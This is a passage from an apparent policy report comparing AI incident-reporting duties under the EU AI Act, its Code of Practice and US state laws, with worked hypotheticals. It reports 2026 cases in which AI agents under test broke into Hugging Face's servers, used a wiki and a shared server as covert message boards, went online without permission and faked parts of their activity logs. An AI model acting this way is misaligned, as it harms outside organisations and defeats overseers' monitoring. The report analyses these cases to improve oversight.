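| If nobody acknowledges | Call the deputy, then the regulator's duty line |
| Updates | Within two hours, then every four hours until the list of affected systems is complete |
| Last check | 1 October 2026, by telephone |
| Last test | 1 October 2026, by the night shift; acknowledged in 6 minutes |
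| Person responsible for the entry | The developer's head of incident response |

The developer cannot write such an entry for a victim it has never heard of, such as the payroll company in the earlier example. It can instead plan in advance to look for a published security contact, call the company that hosts the victim's server, and ask the national emergency team to help find someone with authority over the system. A general enquiries address should be the last resort, though OpenAI used a public mailbox for its notice about the Medicare portal breach. If the developer has to use one, it should keep phoning until someone confirms that the right team has the message.

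## The European Union's four deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to developers of what the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". After a serious incident, they must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. Developers can therefore add the office to their contact lists well in advance. Models in this category can do many kinds of task and could cause harm on a large scale. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Act's safety duties bind every company that has used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model deployed in the Union, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

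Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to track, document and report "without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm group act legal. The article gives no number of days. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets four deadlines in its Safety and Security chapter.

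| First report due within | Trigger |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights |
| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights |

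A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Under the Code, any unauthorised access to the stored weights, whether by an intruder or the model itself, counts as a serious incident.

The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A developer that reads about a blackout in the news has no deadline until it connects the blackout with its model. A report is due even without proof if the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model directly or indirectly led to the harm. The wording leaves some doubt about whether suspicion counts as awareness, so a cautious developer would start counting from its first reasonable suspicion.

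Article 55 forbids undue delay regardless of the deadline, so a developer that has the facts on the first day should not wait until the fifth to report them. However, the Code excuses late reports "in exceptional circumstances", a phrase its glossary does not define.

### From first report to final report

The first report must contain seven items, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
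- the harm, and the victim or affected group
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or intends to do
- anything it recommends that the authorities do

If the developer lacks any of these, it notes what is missing and files the report anyway. It can provide the root cause later, along with any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

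While the incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must cover everything, including the root cause. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer therefore has considerable influence over when the 60 days begin. It gains little by delaying that date, because the four-week updates continue until then. It has more to gain by declaring an incident resolved too early, because it can then go up to 60 days without reporting.

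The developer must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. It also has to collect information before an incident occurs, because logs may be scattered or overwritten by the time it learns of one. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

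### A stolen model and a power cut

A hypothetical case shows how the deadlines combine. An intruder copies a model's weights and uses the model to attack an electricity company, destroying several large transformers and causing a power cut. A week after the developer discovers the theft, investigators trace the power cut to the stolen model.

| Day | Event | Next deadline under the Code |
|---|---|---|
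| 0 | The developer's staff confirm the theft | First report on the theft by day 5 |
| 4 | The developer reports the theft | Update by day 32 |
| 5 | The power cut begins | None for the power cut, because the developer does not know of the link |
| 7 | Investigators show the developer evidence that makes the link likely | First report on the power cut by day 9 |
| 8 | The developer reports the power cut | Update on the power cut by day 36 |
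| 32 | It updates both reports | Updates by day 60 |
| 60 | It updates both reports again | Updates by day 88 |
| 70 | It completes its corrective measures for both incidents | Final reports by day 130 |
| 130 | It files both final reports | Keep these reports for at least five more years |

The two-day deadline for the power cut runs from day 7, when the developer learned of the link. Had it run from the cut itself, it would have expired that same day. The developer could not wait to report the power cut in the day 32 update on the theft, because disruption of critical infrastructure has its own trigger. The Code lets a developer combine "multiple similar serious incidents" in one set of reports, but a theft and a power cut are hardly similar.

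The destroyed transformers also affect the deadline. If the company had restored power after six hours with no lasting damage, the developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. The attack would still be a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report would be due on day 12 instead of day 9. Staff who work from a summary could miss this difference, since Kodama and Chen list the trigger only as "serious disruption to critical infrastructure".

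The developer may never recover the weights, but the words "if possible" in the definition of resolution allow it to close the case once it has dealt with the remaining risks as well as it can.

### Who receives the reports

Every report goes to the AI Office. National authorities must also receive one "as appropriate" under Article 55, or "as applicable" under the Code. Neither phrase specifies which of the Union's 27 countries a developer should notify about a model used in all of them. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, gives an ordered procedure for identifying the one national team to notify.

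The Code's reporting commitment names these recipients but gives no telephone number or mailbox, so developers have to find contact details themselves. The Commission published a reporting form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal points out that the form has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last. An official could therefore mistake an old report for the latest one. Developers can prevent this by writing the stage, date and time at the top.

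The developer must identify the victim in its report, but the reporting commitment does not require it to tell the victim. It does not have to tell the public either, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also points out. The Code requires developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model risk reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but it has no such rule for incident reports. Other laws may fill part of the gap. For example, European data-protection law can require a company to warn people whose personal data have leaked. In the power-cut case, though, the electricity company would have to rely on the authorities for any warning about the stolen model.

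### Legal status and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Kodama and Chen note that xAI also accepted the Safety and Security chapter and that Meta declined to sign.

Meta still has to obey Article 55, but must show its compliance by other adequate means. Under Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, such a company should explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. The Code's deadlines are therefore a likely benchmark even for non-signatories. For signatories, following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Missing the Code's five-day limit would not automatically break the Act either, but the developer would have trouble showing that it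 had reported "without undue delay".

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally, according to Lawfare. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

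By 1 September the Commission had already used these powers to send formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to the news agency EFE in Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the companies.

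These cases depend on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI blamed its break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, chiefly on a research model that it never released. On a literal reading, Article 55 might not cover such a model.

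Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who reads the rules more broadly. According to the official, the Commission will not apply them during testing, but considers that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Code partly supports this reading, because signatories promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the Code also adopts the Act's definitions, so a company could argue that the exclusion for research carries over. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Until a court rules on the question, a developer that reports an escape takes less legal risk than one that relies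 on the exclusion.

### Reports known to the public

At least one incident report is known to exist, but its text is not public. On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used a German wiki as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. The Next Web calls it the first serious-incident report since the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but adds that nobody has explained which obligation it falls under.

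The evidence on other incidents is less clear. At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their break-ins before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The bilateral contacts the officials described may or may not have included a formal report under Article 55.

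A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, which is named after a service that distributes software packages (*EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported, so the missing report does not by itself prove a breach.

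In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information on any. The Chinese developer Z.ai said in its response to the institute's survey that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at the relevant government agencies.

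### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act contains another reporting duty with similar deadlines. It applies to companies that provide finished high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to run a water supply. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), treats this duty as separate from the one in Article 55. If a hiring system built on a general-purpose model caused serious harm, the system's provider and the model's developer might each have to report it.

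The system's provider would notify the market surveillance authority, a national regulator of product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider generally has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident. It has 10 days to report a death and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the same deadlines as under the Code. Article 73 allows two days for a widespread infringement of people's rights, whereas the Code allows 15. Article 73 has no separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

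Providers of many systems will have less to report under Article 73. If another European law, such as one on cybersecurity or financial resilience, already requires an equivalent report, the draft guidance generally limits the Article 73 duty to violations of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

The Union has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so its reporting duty should take practical effect on the same dates. Until then, Article 55 is the only part of the AI Act that requires companies to report serious incidents.

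### Intrusions without visible damage

Ranking incidents by type of harm makes the Code easy to apply. An employee can tell that someone has copied the weights or that someone has died without estimating how much damage will follow. However, the deadlines don't vary with scale. A developer has ten days to report an incident whether it kills one person or a hundred, and five days to report the theft of a model whether that model is obsolete or the most dangerous one it has.

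Developers have ten days to report a death but less time to report a stolen file, which may also seem odd. One justification is that a report cannot reverse a death but might still help prevent misuse of the file. Tracing a death to a model may also take longer. But a fault that has killed one person could kill another within the ten days, so the authorities would want to know sooner.

The payroll break-in shows a larger gap. Until somebody uses the copied passwords, only the five-day limit could apply, and only if the breach was "serious", which the developer's own staff would have to decide.

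A developer that wanted to avoid reporting a cybersecurity breach could also argue that a breach is not a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. A company that never signed the Code could make this argument more easily than a signatory, which has promised to report breaches within five days.

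In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise laws that require a report only after harm has occurred. They discuss American state laws, which set a much higher bar for reporting than the EU does, but part of their reasoning applies in Europe. Governments will usually hear of a disaster without a report, so a duty limited to disasters adds little to what they know. Staff deciding whether an event shows a serious risk also often need information that an investigation would produce. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. The Code already covers theft, but loss of control by itself does not trigger a report, and OpenAI's wiki incident fits none of the Code's categories neatly.

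The Commission could close much of this gap by also requiring developers to report any case in which a model accesses a third party's system without permission. It could allow 15 days for cases without visible damage and keep the shorter limits for the rest. Developers would then report the payroll break-in without first arguing about whether a copied password file is serious.

### Recognising the model's involvement

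Each deadline in the Code starts only when the developer knows, or at least suspects, that its model played a part. In the invented case, the intruder runs the stolen model on other computers, so the developer has no logs of the attack on the electricity company. The developer depends on the investigators to recognise the model and tell it that the model was used.

The same weakness affects models that the developer still controls. The Next Web observes that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the agents on the wiki. To reduce the problem, the Code requires developers to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the developer or the authorities. These steps are useful, but none sets a time limit for investigating a credible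 tip. If nobody reads a warning for three weeks, the developer can claim that it was unaware of the incident during that time.

A stricter rule could start the deadline when the developer receives a credible outside report, or require the developer to assess such reports within a day or two. Developers would then have to read many mistaken reports, because people often blame an AI model for ordinary software faults. The extra work seems acceptable for companies of this size if the rule requires only a quick assessment of each report, not a full inquiry.

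### Days or hours

The Code's limits are longer than the 15 minutes allowed at a nuclear plant or the 24 hours in the Cyber Resilience Act, and there is a reasonable case for the extra time. The first report has to describe a chain of events and the evidence that a model was involved, which staff can rarely establish within a few hours. The engineers who understand the incident also have to stop it. Arnold and Llerena argue that many incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, may allow longer deadlines so that companies can concentrate on containment.

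How soon a report is needed also depends on who receives it. The AI Office supervises companies and does not repair the damage itself, so it can usually wait a few days for an accurate account.

This reasoning is weaker when an early notice could prevent further harm. In the invented case, the developer reported the theft on day 4 and the power cut began on day 5. A warning on day 1 would have given the authorities four days instead of one to alert the operators of power grids and other likely targets. The authorities could not have known which company the thief would attack, but the operators could have watched their networks more closely.

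Arnold and Llerena suggest a compromise that would suit the Code. Where a full report would interfere with containment, the developer would send only a simple notice and supply the details after the incident. If weights were stolen, the developer could use the notice to state within 24 hours which model was taken, when, and whether the thief may still have access. The seven-item report would still be due by day 5. For this to help, the AI Office would need a list of the national teams to call and someone on duty to read the notice, even on weekends.

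## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the main incident-reporting duties for frontier developers come from state laws. California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold. They define a reportable incident in the same way but differ on how soon a developer must report it and to whom.

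### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- a death or physical injury caused by the theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, or by unauthorised access to them
- harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk becomes reality
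- a death or physical injury caused by a frontier model that has escaped control
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

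Deception is therefore the only event that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. The wording on catastrophic risk is also open to dispute. If an agent's cyberattack injures three people, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk has materialised, because the harm is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. The developer would probably still have to report the attack as a loss of control, unless a human user had directed the agent throughout.

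### Two deadlines with different recipients

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident within 24 hours. The law gives law enforcement and public safety agencies as examples, but the developer has to choose which authority to tell.

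This flexibility is useful because a police force or fire service near the danger can act on a warning, while a state office in California may only be able to pass it on. But it also means that staff must choose a recipient in the first hours of an emergency. If an AI agent were interfering with a water supply in Ohio, staff might consider the local police, the state's emergency agency or a federal agency. SB 53 has no order of preference like the one in Europe's Cyber Resilience Act. A developer can prepare by adding an authority for each likely type of emergency to its contact list.

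A summary of the law can obscure the fact that the two deadlines have different recipients. Kodama and Chen's guide for laboratory staff lists both deadlines in a table of reports to Cal OES and quotes the wording about another authority only in a footnote. An employee relying on the table might send an urgent warning to an office that cannot act on it in time.

The law makes the 15-day reporting duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, which could mean that the 24-hour notice replaces the 15-day report or that both are required. A cautious developer would send both, because local police have no duty to forward a notice to Cal OES.

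SB 53's 24-hour deadline also has a gap. It applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, and a loss of control is not a critical safety incident until it has caused death or injury. If an agent seized control of a hospital's ventilators but had not yet harmed a patient, the law, read literally, would not require the developer to warn anyone unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The legislature could close the gap by applying the 24-hour deadline to any loss of control that threatens life.

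SB 53 does not define discovery either. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face stopped a break-in by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. If discovery means making that connection, a developer's 15 days can begin well after the victim knows of the attack.

### What happens to a report in California

Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a secure portal through a link or QR code. It lists no telephone line. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. That is much less than the seven items the European Code requires in a first report, so it is hard to see why a developer would need 15 days to complete the form.

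Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. If a victim notices a rogue agent before the developer does, officials might not read the victim's report.

Cal OES and the state's attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not list victims or other developers as recipients, and it sets no deadline for sharing reports. Its reporting section also does not empower Cal OES to order a developer to stop a test or repair a fault.

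Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law because the legislature concluded that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

No incident report under SB 53 from 2026 is publicly known. Developers may still have filed some, because neither they nor Cal OES has to announce a report. The first summary should at least show whether developers filed any. If they filed only one or two, Cal OES may be able to say little about them without revealing which company was involved.

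Large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller developers that train frontier models have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to.

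Large developers have two other duties that may reveal incidents. They must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A model's escape during internal use could appear in that summary, though perhaps months after it happened. They must also publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for breaking it. If a developer promised in its framework to warn affected parties within a day, the attorney general could enforce that promise, which also gives developers a reason to keep such promises vague.

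### The final texts in New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, changed considerably after the legislature first passed it in 2025. The law firm Willkie (2025) described a version that also covered incidents giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a near miss could have been reportable. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

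The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that version and adopted California's four kinds of incident. It also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations.

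New York's current reporting rules are in the State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers the same four kinds of incident and also allows 72 hours, but counts them only from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

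| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | Same | Same |
| Start of the deadline | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
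| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovering the risk, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| First annual summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

New York's notification deadline runs from a developer's reasonable belief that an incident has occurred or from its formal determination. The reasonable belief will usually come first, but a developer could argue that the word "or" lets it count from the later determination. The Illinois law leaves no room for this argument. A developer subject to both laws should count from its first reasonable belief.

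Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads the Illinois law as requiring the 24-hour notice separately from the 72-hour report. New York's law repeats the phrase "subject to" from California's, so in both states it is unclear whether one notice can replace the other. All three laws have the gap for an agent that threatens lives but has not yet injured anyone.

New York and Illinois improve on California in one respect by requiring each large developer to file a statement naming three contacts for questions from the government. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and sooner if the information changes materially. Illinois can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information. A state official with an urgent question should therefore have a current number to call. The statutes do not give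 developers a similar list, so a developer with an urgent notice still has to find the appropriate authority.

### One incident and five notices

In this hypothetical incident, all three laws are in force. During an internal test, an agent reaches the internet and enters the building controls of a hospital in Illinois. It switches off the ventilation in one ward, and two patients are injured. The hospital's engineers think the equipment has failed.

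At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer's staff find the agent's commands in their logs and read a local news report about the patients. They now have a reasonable belief that a loss of control has caused bodily injury. They also see that the agent left a program that could switch off the ventilation again, so there is an imminent risk. At 17:00 on Wednesday, investigators confirm that the agent caused the injuries.

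- By 09:00 on Tuesday 2 March, the developer must warn an appropriate authority. All three laws describe this recipient in the same words, so one notice to the right authority could satisfy all of them.
- By 09:00 on Thursday 4 March, it must report to the Illinois emergency management agency, the Illinois attorney general and the New York office. If New York's deadline ran from Wednesday's determination, the developer would have until 17:00 on Saturday.
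- By Tuesday 16 March, it must report to Cal OES, if Monday counts as the day of discovery.

1 urgent notice + 2 reports to Illinois + 1 to New York + 1 to California = 5 notices

If the developer also offers the model in Europe, it may owe the AI Office a sixth.

The hospital, like the payroll company, is not among the recipients. The developer could meet every American deadline and the hospital could still learn of the incident from the police, so the developer should call the hospital first.

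Reporting the same facts four times takes little effort, because each state asks for much the same short description, but corrections are harder to manage. Each law allows but does not require a developer to amend its report. If the developer discovers on Friday that the agent entered a second hospital and does not amend its reports, the Illinois and New York offices could continue working from a report that mentions only one. If it does send a correction, it has to send it to every office that received the first version.

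From 2027, California's longer deadline will have little practical effect on a developer covered by all three laws. Once it has written a report for Illinois on the third day, the developer gains almost nothing by waiting until the fifteenth to send the same text to Cal OES.

### The case for a single federal recipient

The Trump administration wants a comprehensive federal law to replace the patchwork of state rules. The best argument for handling incident reports federally is that three states now have to set up offices with staff who understand frontier models, can keep secrets and are available at short notice, for what may be a handful of reports a year. A federal office could spread that cost across the country. It would also be better placed to contact a victim in any state, or another government if an AI agent had entered a system abroad.

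It is less clear that a federal office would spot patterns better. A developer that offers its model nationwide will normally have to report to all three states, so each should see nearly the same incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national compliance standard. One federal office would also be a single point of failure. In the Optus outage, an unread mailbox delayed the federal department's response by a day, and duplicate notices give some protection against such delays.

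All three states have prepared for an eventual federal duty. In California, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require any report to California. A developer uses this route by declaring its intention to Cal OES and then following the federal standard. If it breaks that standard, it also violates California law. Because a guidance document can qualify, California could enforce a voluntary federal standard against developers that had opted into it.

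New York has a similar provision but requires the developer to send the state a copy of every incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits equivalent to the state's own, as Morrison Foerster notes. A federal law that dealt well with incidents but did not require audits would therefore replace the report to California, reduce New York's to a copy of the federal one, and leave both Illinois reports in place.

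Congress had not passed a comparable law by 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," he said, according to the Springfield Business Journal. He blamed the delay on special interests that profit from a lack of regulation.

A federal law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act could replace the state reports if the states designated it as equivalent, which would happen only if its reporting duty were at least as strong as theirs. Congress could also override the state laws directly. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and its preemption clause does not require the federal law to be equivalent. If Congress overrode the state duties before a federal office was ready to receive reports, developers could temporarily have no duty to report incidents to any American authority.

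### Too many reports or too few

California's high thresholds were a political compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One narrowed several categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

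In an earlier press release, the sponsor's office in the California State Senate said developers would have to report, for example, threats involving weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model. Under the final text, a developer does not have to report suffering a major cyberattack or losing control of a model if nobody is injured and the damage stays below the catastrophic level.

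There are sound arguments for requiring reports only when someone has been injured. Staff can usually establish whether someone has been hurt, but people may disagree for weeks about whether an event showed a higher risk. Trivial reports could also overwhelm a small state office. For example, if a developer ran 100,000 agent tests a day and one in a thousand agents tried to open a blocked connection, there would be 100 attempts a day to consider reporting.

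100,000 × 0.001 = 100 reports a day

No state office could investigate 100 such reports a day, and a serious one could easily go unnoticed among them. A developer might also monitor its agents less closely if every finding created legal work. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar concern about volume when it argues that near misses should be reported through voluntary channels.

The argument about volume is weaker for intrusions into other people's systems. Far fewer of those 100 agents, and probably none on most days, would get through the blocked connection and into an outside company's server. Few companies train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, so even a rule covering every successful intrusion should produce a manageable number of reports.

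Under the present thresholds, the developer would not have to report the payroll break-in to any of the three states, because it injured nobody, cost far less than $1 billion and did not involve deceiving the developer.

The three states' laws have the same gap for model theft. If an intruder copied the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would not have to report it until the theft had led to death, injury or a catastrophe. By then, the report would have lost most of its value as a warning. Under the European Code, the developer would report the theft within five days. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition, which also counts theft of weights that results in property damage. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but does not affect what the developer must report.

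The provision on deception can cover some incidents that injure nobody, but its limits are hard to judge. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a finding by the research organisation METR that the agents in the Hugging Face case faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. The test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception may not apply. But the developer must also decide whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased" risk of a catastrophe, and could reasonably conclude that a break-in at one software company did not show this.

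Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the July break-ins did not trigger SB 53. State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told the same outlet he believed that SB 1047, his broader 2024 bill, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, which OpenAI's leaders had opposed.

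OpenAI has since moved closer to Wiener's position. In August 2026, a month after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover cases in which a model bypasses a third party's security. Such a rule would have added little burden for OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, which it had already disclosed publicly, but it would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

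The proposal deserves support regardless of OpenAI's motives. Staff can often tell from their logs on the first day whether an agent has bypassed an outsider's security, without having to predict a catastrophe. The rule would cover the payroll break-in and exclude the 100 blocked connections. It is also clearer than New York's abandoned test of "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, which would have covered more kinds of near miss but left developers to argue about what the evidence showed.

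A rule about third parties would not cover theft of the developer's own weights. To cover it, California could remove the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from its provision on model weights, perhaps keeping them for minor unauthorised access by employees. Unless New York and Illinois both made the same change, developers would have to apply three different triggers as well as three sets of deadlines.

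## Break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August, and Google confirmed one in September after a press report. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face has by far the best-documented dates.

### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dated the first leak of confidential data from a Hugging Face production server to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 13 July, the agents had run their own commands on 41 servers and taken full control of at least one. They had also collected working passwords and keys, read some internal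 data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and stopped it. Its staff replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company advised users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact any affected partners and customers directly. It still did not know then whose agents had attacked it or which model they used.

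Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained attack commands, so they switched to a model they could run on their own machines. Meanwhile, OpenAI held transcripts of what its agents had done. If OpenAI had given notice early, Hugging Face could have asked for a list of what the agents had taken.

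### Warning signs inside OpenAI

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board, and agents accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on that server in July did not know about the message board or its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run had already found six Hugging Face users' publicly visible access tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. Even so, if OpenAI had agreed in advance to report any login to an outsider's system, it would have had something to report 46 days before agents reached Hugging Face's own servers in July.

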